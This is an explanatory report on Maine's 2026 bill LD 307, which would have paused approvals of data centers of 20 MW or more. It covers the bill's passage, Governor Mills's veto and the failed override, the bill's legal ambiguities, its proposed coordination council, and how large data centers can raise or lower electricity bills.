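# Maine's 2026 data center moratorium bill (LD 307): passage, veto and aftermath

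## Large data centers and Maine's situation in early 2026

In April 2026 Maine's Legislature passed LD 307, a bill to pause the approval of large data centers, those with a load of 20 megawatts (MW) or more, until November 1, 2027. No other state legislature had passed such a pause, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). In the final votes on April 14, the House passed the bill 79 to 62 and the Senate 21 to 13, according to LegiScan's *ME LD307* (2026). Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat then running for the U.S. Senate, vetoed it on April 24 because it made no exception for a project at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. On April 29 the House voted 72 to 65 in favor of overriding the veto, according to the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026). That was 20 votes short of the 92 needed (two-thirds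 of those voting), so the bill died.

### What a data center is

A data center is a building, or part of one, that mainly houses computers for processing, storing and sending data, with the cooling they need. Juliet Homer, an engineer at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a federal research laboratory, described the main types in June 2026 for the Maine Data Center Advisory Council (2026), a study body that Mills created after the veto. Many organizations run an "enterprise" data center on their own premises for their own use. A small one draws 1 to 5 MW and a large one 20 to 60 MW. In a "colocation" center, several customers rent space in a shared building, which may cover from 2,000 to more than 100,000 square feet. The largest are "hyperscale" sites, which companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google run to serve millions of users over the internet. These typically draw 100 MW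 or more, and a big campus draws several hundred. The 20 MW threshold in LD 307 was therefore at the upper end of what a single organization builds for itself, and far below a hyperscale campus.

Artificial intelligence has shifted demand toward larger data centers. AI systems need much more computing power than ordinary business software, and their servers are packed tightly and run hot. Homer's slides included an estimate that one rack (a cabinet of servers) built for AI now draws 50 to 120 kilowatts or more. At that rate, 20 MW would run roughly 170 to 400 racks, not counting the power needed for cooling. Some utilities now receive requests to connect single data centers of 500 or 1,000 MW.

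Ian Hoffman of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, another federal laboratory, told the council at its July meeting that centers training AI models can swing sharply between high and low power use, which makes it harder to keep the grid stable. He added that mid-sized centers with a mix of work may not pose the same problem. According to the Maine Data Center Advisory Council's (2026) summary of the meeting, Hoffman also reported that data centers used 4.7 percent of U.S. electricity in 2024 and that the laboratory projects 11.8 percent by 2030.

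The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) gives a wide range for that projection, from 9.5 to 15.3 percent. Forecasting is hard partly because some requests that developers file with utilities are speculative. The laboratory instead uses data on planned shipments of computer equipment, which is probably a sounder basis, though those plans can change too. Researchers expect data centers to account for more than 40 percent of the growth in U.S. electricity demand over five years, according to *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026).

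### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

Load is the electric power a customer draws at a given moment, measured in megawatts (MW). A megawatt is a million watts. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is an amount of energy. A 1 MW load that runs for one hour uses 1 MWh, or 1,000 of the kilowatt-hours (kWh) that appear on a household bill. Both measures matter for data centers because engineers must size wires, substations and power plants for the highest load, while the fuel burned depends on the energy used over time.

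Take a data center that draws 20 MW in every hour of the year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the site uses

20 MW × 8,760 hours = 175,200 MWh.

Maine's retail electricity sales totaled 11,341,591 MWh in 2024, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Maine Electricity Profile 2024* (2025), so this data center would use the equivalent of about 1.5 percent of the state's sales. The average Maine household used 550 kWh a month that year, according to the agency's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*, or 6.6 MWh over twelve months. The data center would use as much electricity as about 26,500 households, in a state with 742,549 residential customers. A 100 MW hyperscale site running at full load would use the equivalent of 7.7 percent of Maine's sales.

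Homer's slides equated 20 MW with only about 15,000 homes. That conversion implies that each home uses about 970 kWh a month, far more than a Maine household uses, which explains the lower count. The 175,200 MWh figure is also an upper limit, since a real data center does not run at its maximum load every hour.

### Why Maine had few data centers

Maine had nine data centers at the time of the veto, according to Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, a Bloomberg story. A guide for developers by the law firm Foley Hoag cited a count of eight. None of them was a large-scale development of the kind the bill addressed. On February 5, when LD 307 would only have set up a study council, Colan (2026), in *Testimony Before the Energy, Utilities and Technology Committee*, told lawmakers on behalf of the state's energy department that Maine faced no significant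 pressure from large projects, and that this made it a good time to plan. In its 2026 forecast, the regional grid operator identified only two large data center or cryptocurrency projects in formal study across the six New England states, with a combined load of up to 285 MW.

The price of electricity is one reason. Maine's customers paid an average of 19.66 cents per kWh in 2024, compared with 12.94 cents nationally, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *United States Electricity Profile 2024* (2025). Maine's industrial customers paid 12.46 cents, below the New England industrial average of 16.28 cents, according to the agency's *2024 Total Electric Industry* price table. But in Pennsylvania, which has drawn far more data centers, the industrial price was 7.87 cents. For the 20 MW example, the yearly bill would be about $21.8 million at Maine's industrial price and $13.8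 million at Pennsylvania's. An actual data center might negotiate special terms or buy on the wholesale market, so these figures show only roughly how large Maine's disadvantage is.

The other deterrents Hoffman listed were slow permitting and grid connections, and Maine's distance from population centers and fiber-optic cable. Foley Hoag was more optimistic about fiber. Maine has an 1,100-mile open-access network called the Three-Ring Binder, with links to Canada and the rest of the U.S. internet, and in 2025 a state authority began building another 530 miles. Both views can be right, because good cable within Maine does not bring the state closer to big cities or to the existing clusters of cloud data centers. According to Homer, centers that answer AI users' queries tend to be built near those clusters.

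Maine does have some advantages for data centers. Its cool climate reduces the work of cooling the machines, land is fairly cheap, and water is available. The state also has underused power lines. Electricity demand in Maine has drifted down over two decades as equipment became more efficient, solar panels spread and factories closed. Celina Cunningham, the acting energy commissioner, told the Advisory Council that the fall in industrial sales had left underused grid equipment at old industrial sites. A closed mill that already has a heavy-duty connection is attractive to a developer facing a long wait for a new one.

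Three proposals came up repeatedly in early 2026:

- Jay: a $550 million data center at the closed paper mill, about 60 miles north of Portland.
- Sanford: a project in southern Maine that, along with Jay, dominated the floor debate on the bill, as Budion (2026) reported in *Landmark data center moratorium passes Maine Legislature*.
- Loring: a data center at a former Air Force base in Limestone, in the far north, that would run on hydroelectric power from New Brunswick, Canada.

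### Who decides what

No single body in Maine approves data centers. Towns and cities control zoning and land use and issue building permits. In the large areas of the state that have no local government, the Land Use Planning Commission takes on that role. Local governments can stop a project. In December 2025, the Lewiston City Council voted down a proposed 24 MW data center, partly because of strong public opposition.

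The Maine Department of Environmental Protection handles state environmental permits. The broadest, under the Site Location of Development Act, is required when a project disturbs more than 20 acres or creates more than three acres of buildings, pavement or other hard surface. Other permits cover wetlands, air emissions and wastewater discharges. None of these permits depends on how much electricity a project would use.

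The Public Utilities Commission (PUC), the state agency that regulates electric, gas and water utilities, has authority over data centers because they are large utility customers. It regulates the local distribution network, sets the terms on which utilities serve data centers, and decides how utilities recover their costs through customers' bills. Power plants in Maine and the rest of New England compete to sell electricity in regional markets, so the PUC does not set the wholesale price. It does run the auction that sets the default supply price, which about 90 percent of households pay.

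ISO New England, a nonprofit, runs those regional markets and the high-voltage grid of the six states, and plans for future demand. *Planning for Large Loads in New England* (Winne, 2026) explained this role to the Advisory Council. ISO New England owns no power lines and has no say over where a data center goes. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees it and regulates transmission, the long-distance part of the grid. Federal rules matter here because large data centers usually connect directly to transmission lines and bypass the local network.

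Northern Maine, including Limestone, is an exception. It has its own grid, which connects to New Brunswick and has a separate administrator, according to the Maine Department of Energy Resources' *Maine Energy Profile* (2026).

Because of this division, the Legislature could keep large data centers out of Maine for a time, but one in Massachusetts or Connecticut could still add to demand in the market that supplies power to most of Maine, and perhaps raise prices in Maine.

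### Timeline, October 2025 to December 2026

- October 2025: A state task force on artificial intelligence recommended that Maine develop a playbook for responding to data center proposals. Developers announced the Loring project the same month.
- December 2025: Lewiston's council rejected the 24 MW proposal.
- February 12, 2026: Representative Melanie Sachs, a Democrat from Freeport and the sponsor of LD 307, proposed adding a pause to the bill. That draft would have run until July 1, 2028, according to Route Fifty's *As data centers look to rural New England, Maine considers a moratorium* (2026).
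- April 14: The House and Senate enacted the bill.
- April 24: Mills vetoed it.
- April 29: The override failed in the House. Mills created the Advisory Council by executive order the same day.
- Spring 2026: After the veto, Sanford's City Council voted to pause data center development for 91 days, as Mainebiz reported in *Maine data center council powers up for first meeting*.
- June 3: The Advisory Council held its first meeting.
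- November 9: The owner of the Jay mill applied for state permits. Governor-elect Hannah Pingree responded the next day that Jay should not be a "testing ground" for data centers, according to Valigra (2026), in *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn't be data center 'testing ground'*.
- November 12: Senator Nicole Grohoski and Representative Sophie Warren, both Democrats who had supported LD 307, announced a plan for new regulation, which Butts (2026) described in *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*.
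- December 2: The new Legislature took office.
- December 4: The Advisory Council's draft report was open for public comment, according to Budion (2026), in *In draft report, advisory council says Maine needs thorough protections*. The draft rules would remove several incentives that developers often seek, as Shepherd (2026) wrote in *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do* a day later. The council's final report is due by January 29, 2027.

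## What LD 307 would have prohibited and created

*Testimony of Representative Melanie Sachs introducing LD 307* (Sachs, 2026) first proposed a study council. The final version of the bill added a pause on government approvals for large data centers to this proposal.

The final text came from two amendments. The Legislature's energy committee wrote the main one, the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* (H-881), which replaced the entire original bill. Representative Drew Gattine, a Democrat from Westbrook, offered the other on April 13, a House amendment (H-1051) that changed how the state would pay for the council. According to the Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Note for House Amendment to Committee Amendment "A"* (2026), H-1051 removed a one-time appropriation of $95,000 from the General Fund, the state's main account. Instead, the Department of Energy Resources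 could ask the PUC to reimburse what it spent on supporting the council. The pause kept the committee's threshold and end date, as the veto letter from the Office of the Governor of Maine (2026) confirms.

The committee also sent the House a competing version, Amendment B (the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*), which would have let developers ask the PUC for an exemption order. Lawmakers chose Amendment A, but Amendment B is still useful for understanding the bill because it defined several things that Amendment A did not.

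### The pause on approvals

Until November 1, 2027, LD 307 would have barred any municipality, state agency or "quasi-independent state entity" (a public body created by the state that runs partly on its own) from accepting an application for a data center with a load of 20 MW or more, or issuing a "permit, certificate or other approval" to develop, build or operate one. The pause would have applied "notwithstanding any provision of law to the contrary", so a town could not have used its own zoning powers to approve a project.

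The ban on accepting applications would have delayed large projects beyond the end of the moratorium. Developers could not have started the review process until November 1, 2027, so the actual delay for a large project would have been the length of the pause plus the months agencies need for review. If the bill had stopped only final decisions, developers could have filed during the pause and had their permits ready for signature on the day it ended.

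The prohibition applied to the governments that issue permits, not to developers, so a company that already had every approval it needed could have kept building. The two big private electric utilities, Central Maine Power and Versant Power, could have continued to study connections and negotiate supply terms, but the PUC, as a state agency, could not have approved a large center's operation. The bill did not cover federal permits. *Maine Could Ban New Data Centers*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, summarized the bill as a pause on construction, which is right in practice for most projects but broader than the text.

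Amendment B would also have bound "quasi-municipal" entities, a term that in Maine covers local water and sewer districts. Amendment A did not include that term, so under it a district might still have approved a water or sewer connection for a project that could get no other permit.

LD 307 defined a data center broadly, as any facility in Maine, freestanding or inside a larger building, that "primarily contains" equipment to process, store and transmit digital information and uses environmental controls, such as cooling, to keep that equipment running. The definition did not mention AI. A bank's own server facility, a site that rents out server space and a cloud company's campus would all have counted if they were big enough, and a cryptocurrency mine probably would have too.

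The committee set an end date for the pause, November 1, 2027, but no start date. Because the bill had no emergency clause, it would have taken effect 90 days after the Legislature adjourned, as ordinary Maine laws do. That would have been in July 2026, so the pause would have lasted a little over 15 months. Beveridge & Diamond described an 18-month pause, which is about the time from the bill's passage to the end date. The pause would have expired without a further vote because the section that created it included its own repeal.

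### Where the 20 MW line falls

Lawyers disagreed about how many projects the threshold would cover. Thompson Hine's *Vetoed, Not Dead*, a law firm's note to clients, described it as covering projects of virtually every commercial size. John Crossley, a partner at the law firm K&L Gates, told the trade publication Construction Dive that it would cover most of the cloud and AI projects that people worry about but still allow single-company centers, smaller colocation sites and centers near the towns they serve. He added that these smaller projects would not replace the work lost to the pause. Crossley's description of the threshold fits the usual project sizes better, since many single-company centers draw only a few megawatts.

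A harder problem is what "load" means. Amendment A did not define it. Amendment B used "electric demand" instead, and defined it as a data center's projected or current electricity usage, added up across a single site or across neighboring parcels under common ownership or control. The difference shows up in ordinary cases:

| Case | Amendment A (passed) | Amendment B (rejected), without an exemption order |
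|---|---|---|
| A site that will never draw more than 19 MW | Allowed | Allowed |
| A site built in two phases of 15 MW each | Unclear: the first phase is under the line, and no rule says whether to count the second | Barred from the start, because projected demand counts |
| Two adjoining 12 MW sites with one owner | Unclear: "facility" could mean each building or the whole campus | Barred, because the two add up to 24 MW |
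| A 30 MW project that has some permits and needs more | Barred from getting the rest, with a possible exception for applications already under review | Barred from getting the rest |
| An existing 15 MW center that adds 10 MW | Probably barred if the work needs a permit, though an owner could argue that only the added 10 MW counts | Barred if the work needs a permit, because the total is 25 MW |

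Even the 19 MW case is simple only if everyone measures load the same way. A data center's load could mean its peak draw, its average draw, or the amount its utility has agreed to supply. It could also include or exclude cooling and other equipment. If that equipment adds 30 percent, a center whose computers use 16 MW draws 20.8 MW in total. The natural reading of a data center "with a load of 20 megawatts" includes cooling, but a developer near the threshold would have had a reason to argue otherwise.

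This question mattered for the data center planned at the former Loring Air Force Base. Versant Power had agreed to supply 24 MW to a warehouse that already had 2 MW, according to The County's *Maine's proposed data center ban could restrict facility planned at Loring*. The developer, LiquidCool Solutions, had talked of growing to as much as 50 MW. Its vice chair, Herb Zien, said of a 20 MW cap, "We can live with that, I think." His answer assumes the center could open as long as its actual use stayed below the cap. An official who went by the supply agreement would have counted 26 MW and refused. A New York bill from the same year avoided the problem by covering any data center "capable of using" 20 MW or more, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

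It is also unclear whether the pause would have covered growth at Loring that needed no permit. Zien had called the building "almost move-in ready". If a company could add servers in an existing hall without a public body's approval, the pause would not have stopped it, even as the load passed 20 MW. Amendment B would have limited such growth only for projects with an exemption order. Those projects could not have exceeded the demand in their petitions without the PUC's consent, and the PUC could not have approved an increase that took a center's draw from the utility above 100 MW.

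Crossley mainly criticized the fixed threshold for giving developers odd incentives. A company that needs more power in its second year would have to stop or split the campus "across parcels, phases or entities", which adds cost and invites permit disputes. Splitting by parcel or phase might have worked under Amendment A. Amendment B would have prevented most splits, since it counted even separate companies together if one owner controlled them and their land adjoined. It would not have covered two unconnected developers side by side, or one developer with sites a mile apart.

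These gaps may not have mattered much in 15 months. A developer planning a campus of several hundred megawatts gains little from a 19 MW first phase, and might not risk the money without knowing what rules would apply to the rest. The gaps would probably have mattered most to developers with projects between about 15 and 50 MW, and to the officials deciding which of those projects the bill covered.

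### Projects that already had permits

The pause would have stopped a partly approved project at its next approval without canceling any permits it already held. The Jay project was in this position. In the letter, the governor described it as under contract and holding several permits. According to Thompson Hine, it had 82 MW of power available through the old mill's agreement with Central Maine Power.

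LD 307's effect on applications that an agency was already reviewing is less clear. The Maine Legislature's *§302. Construction and effect of repealing and amending Acts*, a general law, protects "pending" proceedings from changes in the law. An application counts as pending only after the reviewing body has conducted at least one substantive review of whether the project meets the criteria for approval.

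Maine's highest court had just applied that rule strictly. In August 2024 two companies applied to grow medical cannabis in the town of Scarborough. On September 4 the town council voted to require a 1,000-foot gap between such sites and homes, and it later turned the companies down because they could not meet the new rule. Connors (2026), in *Shark Tank Strategies, LLC et al. v. Town of Scarborough*, wrote for the court on March 10 that the applications had not been pending, because staff had looked at them but the council had not begun to judge them against the criteria. The court considered whether they were pending when the council voted, rather than when the new rule later took effect.

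If courts treated a state law the same way, a developer who rushed to file between the Legislature's vote and July 2026 would have gained no protection from having a pending application. But a permit fully issued before the law took effect would have remained valid.

A developer whose application had already had substantive review would have had a better argument. The opinion quotes a 1988 statement of the Legislature's intent that new laws, including moratoria, should apply to applications that have not yet had such a review, which implies that they should not apply to those that have. The state would have answered that this protection is only a rule for interpreting laws, and does not hold when a law applies to pending cases in "clear and unequivocal language". LD 307 strongly worded its ban, barring agencies from issuing permits despite any other law, but it did not mention pending applications,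 so a judge could have ruled for either side. Amendment B went further by also forbidding officials to "make finally effective" an approval, which would have blocked permits that were granted but not yet final.

### Vested rights, takings and other challenges

LD 307 never became law, so no court ruled on it. Lawyers described the likely legal challenges to moratoria in general, mostly in notes to clients who build data centers.

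A developer has a "vested right" when it has gone so far under a valid permit that the state can no longer revoke it. Maine's leading case on large projects is the Maine Supreme Judicial Court's *NECEC Transmission LLC v. Bureau of Parks & Lands*, a 2022 ruling about a power line through western Maine that voters had tried to stop by referendum. The court held that the state could not apply the referendum law retroactively if the builder had vested rights in the project. Under the test described in National Law Review's *Due Process, Retroactive Laws, and Vested Rights in Development Projects*, the developer must have a final permit that no court can still review, the new law must impair that permit retroactively, and the developer must already have spent substantial sums in good faith on the permitted work, including significant, visible construction.

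Few Maine data center projects could have met this test in 2026. A contract and a few early permits do not count as visible construction, and the right to keep one permit does not entitle a developer to the next. Maine courts have also treated developers strictly in zoning cases. *Reasonable Limits on Retroactive Zoning Changes* (2006), a Maine Law Review article, criticized a 2004 decision that let a zoning change block a project proposed months earlier, and called the resulting retroactive power "virtually unlimited". The article objected to the decision as unfair, but the decision is a helpful precedent for a state defending a moratorium.

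A "takings" claim rests on the U.S. Constitution's requirement that the government pay for private property it takes. A regulation can go so far that it amounts to a taking. Vorys' *As Governments Move to Pause Data Center Development, Legal Challenges Are Likely*, published two days after LD 307 passed, explains that a temporary restriction can be a taking but isn't automatically one. Courts consider how long it lasts, how much it costs the owner, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the character of the government's action. In the main precedent, *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Maine's pause would have lasted about half as long, and owners could still have used their land for other purposes, including a smaller data center. The claim therefore looks weak,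 though it would have grown stronger if the Legislature had kept extending the pause.

Another theory Vorys listed is that a moratorium may burden trade between states, since data centers serve customers everywhere. LD 307 did not favor Maine companies over outsiders, so a challenger would have had to show that the burden was clearly excessive compared with the local benefits. Vorys also listed the argument that a government may not single out one kind of business arbitrarily, which it considers stronger where officials apply a moratorium selectively. This suggests that an exception for one named project could have made the bill easier to attack. In 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up data center permits, but Thompson Hine noted that the order does not override state permitting or zoning.

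Developers went to court over local moratoria in 2026, and WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes three of the cases. In Hill County, Texas, a developer sued for $100 million, and the commissioners withdrew their moratorium two weeks after adopting it. The developer later dropped the suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees. The suit included a takings claim, as K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) reported, but it rested mainly on the argument that Texas counties generally have no zoning power. In Imperial County, California, the dispute is over whether the county faced the immediate threat that an emergency ordinance requires.

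Neither argument would apply well in Maine, where the state legislature would have passed an ordinary law under its general powers. The third suit, in Chatham County, North Carolina, is a closer comparison. The developer says it spent more than $11 million on a 750 MW project after the county confirmed in a zoning permit that the use was allowed. A Maine developer in a similar position could have raised a vested-rights claim, but would have had to meet the requirement of visible construction.

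### Local control

The objection that mattered most to the governor was that LD 307 would have overruled towns that wanted a data center, which was a matter of policy more than law. Kaitlyn DeYoung, Crossley's colleague at K&L Gates, told Construction Dive that developers and towns usually bargain over traffic, noise, backup generators, water and who pays for grid upgrades. A statewide pause prevents that bargaining, even for a project that could have met the town's conditions. Jay's town government, the Franklin County commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had all written to Mills asking for an exemption.

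LD 307 would have taken only one power from towns, the ability to approve data centers above 20 MW. Towns could still have refused a large data center, as Lewiston did, or passed their own moratoria on smaller ones.

Sachs replied that a large data center affects more than its host town. "It is regional and statewide impact when they come in," she told Bloomberg Government. She also pointed to secrecy, saying that several projects had come to light only after she proposed the bill. Senator Grohoski argued in the Senate debate, as Budion reported, that Maine did not yet have rules to ensure that such a decision would leave no one it affected worse off. The case for overriding a town depends on how far the costs spread, and it is much weaker if a project uses spare power lines and covers its own costs, as the Jay developers promised. But a town lacks the staff and the authority to check a promise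 about electricity rates beyond its borders.

Crossley thought clear standards for backup generators, noise, water and grid upgrades would do more good than a size cutoff. The bill's supporters also wanted such standards, but they disagreed with Crossley about whether projects should go ahead while the state wrote them.

### The Coordination Council

The second part of LD 307 would have created the Maine Data Center Coordination Council. The commissioner of energy resources, or a deputy, would have chaired it, with 13 other members. Six seats were for state officials or their deputies:

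- the director of the Maine Office of Community Affairs
- the commissioner of economic and community development
- the commissioner of environmental protection
- the chair of the PUC
- the Public Advocate, who represents utility customers
- the president of the Maine Connectivity Authority, the state's broadband agency

The executive director of the Wabanaki Alliance, a coalition of tribal nations, would have held one seat or named someone to fill it. The energy commissioner would have appointed the other six members: one from the Maine Municipal Association, three representing the electric utilities, one from an environmental group and one from a labor organization. The data center industry would have had no seat. Amendment B included a fourteenth seat for an expert in data center design and operation, while Amendment A would have let the chair invite such an expert only as an adviser.

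The council had eight tasks:

- review data center laws that other states had considered or passed
- evaluate forecasts of electricity demand and the effects on the grid in Maine and New England
- find ways to protect ratepayers, such as special rates, impact fees, or requirements that data centers cut their use when power is short
- review how existing state programs and financial tools apply to data centers
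- assess effects on water, emissions, land and host communities, and ways to reduce them
- consider what data developers should have to share, and the use of nondisclosure agreements
- offer towns guidance on judging a proposal, including agreements that guarantee benefits to the community
- recommend clearer roles and timelines for agencies, utilities and towns

The council would have been an advisory body with no power to make rules, although Thompson Hine referred to rulemaking that it would have initiated. The bill required the council to hold at least five meetings, take public comment on its draft findings, and send a final report to the governor and the Legislature's energy committee by February 1, 2027. The committee could then have introduced a bill based on the report.

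The $95,000 would have paid for outside technical help and for someone to run the meetings. Amendment B would have cost $201,608 more, for consultants to help the PUC judge exemption requests. *Budget committee funds data center ban, dozens of other measures during weekend* (Davis, 2026) reported that the Legislature's budget committee had settled on PUC funding the weekend before H-1051 passed. The PUC gets its budget from charges on the utilities it regulates, which can pass them on to customers, so ratepayers rather than taxpayers might have paid for the study. The $95,000 came to only about 13 cents for each residential customer in the state.

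The report was due nine months before the end of the pause, so lawmakers would have had one session to turn the council's advice into law before large projects could apply again. The Legislature's 2027 session is due to end by mid-June, and an ordinary law passed on the last day would take effect in mid-September, about seven weeks before November 1. That would have left an agency very little time to write detailed rules, so the Legislature would have had to put the main requirements in the law itself, pass it early or as an emergency measure, or extend the pause. Otherwise, the pause would have ended and developers could have applied under Maine's existing rules.

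## How a large data center can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills

LD 307 would have asked its council to find ways to protect ratepayers, the customers who pay a utility's regulated charges. The fear was that households would pay for power lines and power plants that data centers needed. That can happen, but a large data center can also lower other customers' bills by helping to pay for the existing grid. *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (Wiser 2025), a set of slides from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, says the effect "could go either way." The outcome depends mostly on how much spare capacity the grid and power plants have, and on who pays for more when it runs out.

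### What a Maine bill pays for

The Maine Department of Energy Resources' *Factors Driving Electricity Prices in Maine* (2026), which presents a study by the consulting firm Brattle, divides the residential electricity price into four parts. The ranges below span the lowest to highest yearly averages from 2015 to 2025. The last column is based on the mechanisms explained in the rest of this section.

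| Part of the bill | Cents per kWh | What it pays for | Likely effect of a new large data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | 6–17 | Electricity, and payments that keep enough power plants available | Raises it if demand grows faster than supply |
| Transmission | 2–5 | The high-voltage network | Lowers it if the lines have room, raises it if utilities must build more |
| Distribution | 5–8 | Local poles, wires and substations, and some storm repairs | Small if the center connects directly to transmission lines |
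| Other | 0–2 | Some long-term power contracts, renewable energy and help for low-income customers | Lowers it slightly if the center pays toward these costs |

Large data centers usually bypass the local distribution network, which costs more than transmission. They put little strain on that network, but they may also contribute little to its cost. A data center can therefore help with only part of a household's delivery charge.

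Customers in all six New England states share the cost of the regional transmission network, while charges for local transmission lines vary by utility. A data center in Maine could therefore add some costs that only nearby customers pay and others that customers in Connecticut help pay.

Maine utilities call most of the "other" part "stranded costs", meaning costs left over from state programs and policies. In debates about data centers, though, the phrase usually means money a utility has spent on equipment that no longer has a customer to pay for it. Stranded costs in this second sense could become a problem if a data center closed early.

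Maine had no large data centers, so they did not cause its recent price increases. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026) reports that the state's residential electricity price rose by 9 cents per kWh between 2019 and 2025, more than in any other state except California. The Brattle study attributes the increase to natural gas prices, storms, aging equipment and inflation. Repairs after the winter storms of 2024 alone added about $20 a month to the average Central Maine Power household's bill, a charge that ended for most customers in July 2026.

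### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up to show how the grid part of a bill works. Suppose a utility has fixed grid costs of $100 million a year and sells 1,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity. A gigawatt-hour is 1,000 MWh. If the utility recovers its costs through one flat charge, each customer pays

$100 million ÷ 1,000 GWh = 10 cents per kWh.

Suppose a 20 MW data center connects and runs at full load all year, using 175.2 GWh. If the grid has room for it, the utility spreads the same costs over 1,175.2 GWh, and the charge falls to about 8.5 cents. But if the utility must spend $30 million a year on upgrades and shares that cost among all its customers, it has to recover $130 million, and the charge rises to about 11.1 cents.

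The break-even point is the amount the data center pays at the old rate:

175.2 GWh × 10 cents per kWh = about $17.5 million a year.

Other customers gain if the upgrades cost less than the added revenue from the data center, and lose if they cost more. *Data Centers and Affordability* (LeBel, Eberle and Griffin, 2026) recommended the same kind of comparison between added costs and added revenue to an Oregon advisory committee.

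| Case | Yearly grid costs | Electricity sold | Charge per kWh | Yearly grid cost for a household using 6.6 MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $100 million | 1,000 GWh | 10.0 cents | $660 |
| It connects, with no upgrades | $100 million | 1,175.2 GWh | 8.5 cents | $562 |
| It connects, with $17.5 million in upgrades | $117.5 million | 1,175.2 GWh | 10.0 cents | $660 |
| It connects, with $30 million in upgrades | $130 million | 1,175.2 GWh | 11.1 cents | $730 |
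| It leaves, and the $30 million remains | $130 million | 1,000 GWh | 13.0 cents | $858 |

The worst case for households occurs if a data center closes or moves long before the utility finishes paying for the wires and substations built to serve it, which takes decades. The remaining customers then pay for upgrades they did not need, without the revenue that was supposed to help cover them.

Two of the assumptions favor the data center. Large users often pay less per kWh than households. At 5 cents instead of 10, the center would bring in only about $8.8 million, so the break-even point would fall by half. The same would happen if the center paid the full rate but drew only 10 MW on average, though the utility might still have to build for the full 20 MW.

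Maine has a better chance than most states of fitting the second row of the table because its closed factories have underused power lines. The developer at Jay relied on this when it promised not to burden ratepayers. But spare capacity on a line at an old mill does not help a project 50 miles away. Even for a project at the mill, it is little indication of whether the region has enough power plants.

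### How new demand changes the price of supply

Supply costs work differently, because a higher market price applies to all the electricity customers buy, including what they were already using. In New England's wholesale market, the grid operator calls on the cheapest power plants first, then adds more expensive ones until it meets demand. The last plant it needs sets the price for all of them. In Brattle's illustration, when demand is 20,000 MW, every running plant receives $45 per MWh, even a wind farm with no fuel costs.

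A data center moves demand a little further along that list. On a mild night, the next plant may be another gas plant with nearly the same costs, so the price hardly changes. On a very cold day, it may burn oil or imported liquefied gas, and the price can jump. A data center that could cut its use for those few hours would affect other customers' bills much less than one that ran at a constant load.

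Existing customers in the invented example use 1,000 GWh a year. If a new load raised the average wholesale price by $1 per MWh, or a tenth of a cent per kWh, they would pay $1 million more a year, or $6.60 per household. In the case with no upgrades, they saved about $14.9 million on grid costs, so the wholesale price would have to rise by nearly $15 per MWh to cancel that saving.

The savings on grid costs stay with one utility's customers, but a higher wholesale price can affect customers throughout New England. The region uses about 117 million MWh a year, so an increase of $1 per MWh would cost its customers about $117 million, including about $11 million in Maine. An increase of 13 cents per MWh would cost the region more than the $14.9 million that the local customers had saved. This extra money would be a transfer from customers to power plant owners rather than a waste. Most Maine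 households would see the change after a delay, because the PUC's auction sets their supply price only once a year, based on what suppliers expect electricity to cost.

The capacity market adds a second charge, which pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, whether or not they run. When forecast demand rises and few new plants are ready, the price of all capacity can increase steeply. Cunningham, the acting energy commissioner, told the Maine Data Center Advisory Council in July that new large loads without new supply raise prices in both the energy and capacity markets, and that customers across the region share the cost.

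### Evidence from regions with many data centers

PJM operates the grid for 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, D.C., including Virginia, which has a very large concentration of data centers. PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per MW per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $333.44 for the year starting in June 2027, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a New Jersey state report. The most recent auction cleared at $325. For a household that draws 2 kilowatts at the peak hour, a price of $28.92 works out to about $21 a year, and $333.44 to about $243. A temporary price cap limited the increase. Without the cap, one of the auctions would have cleared at nearly $530, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues.

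Joseph Bowring heads Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets. He attributed $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the latest auction, or 38 percent, to data centers, the trade publication Utility Dive reported. Over four auctions, the figure was $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion. The firm makes these estimates by calculating what an auction would have cost without the data center load. The result depends on how power plant owners would have behaved. Some might have closed plants if they had expected lower prices, so the true effect could be smaller, but it is unlikely to be small given the size of the price increase.

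Much of that money was for capacity to serve data centers that did not exist yet. PJM normally buys capacity three years ahead, based on forecast demand. In the December 2025 auction, the monitor linked $6.5 billion to data centers, including about $6.2 billion for centers not yet built, according to Utility Dive. Customers will pay these charges even if some of the projects never open.

In 2024, ratepayers in seven PJM states also paid $4.3 billion for transmission projects that connected data centers, according to an analysis that Rivera Rivota and colleagues reviewed. A data center may pay for its own substation, while the utility classifies the larger lines that supply it as reliability improvements and charges all its customers for them. Another study they reviewed associated being near data centers with wholesale price increases of up to 20 percent, compared with places more than 150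 miles away. Developers don't choose sites at random, so some of that difference may have other causes.

However, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that from 2019 to 2024, inflation-adjusted electricity prices fell in the states where demand grew fastest and generally rose where demand shrank. The American Public Power Association reported that the relationship held in a regression, a statistical method that accounted for other influences on price. One would expect this pattern if most states had spare capacity and growth spread fixed costs more widely.

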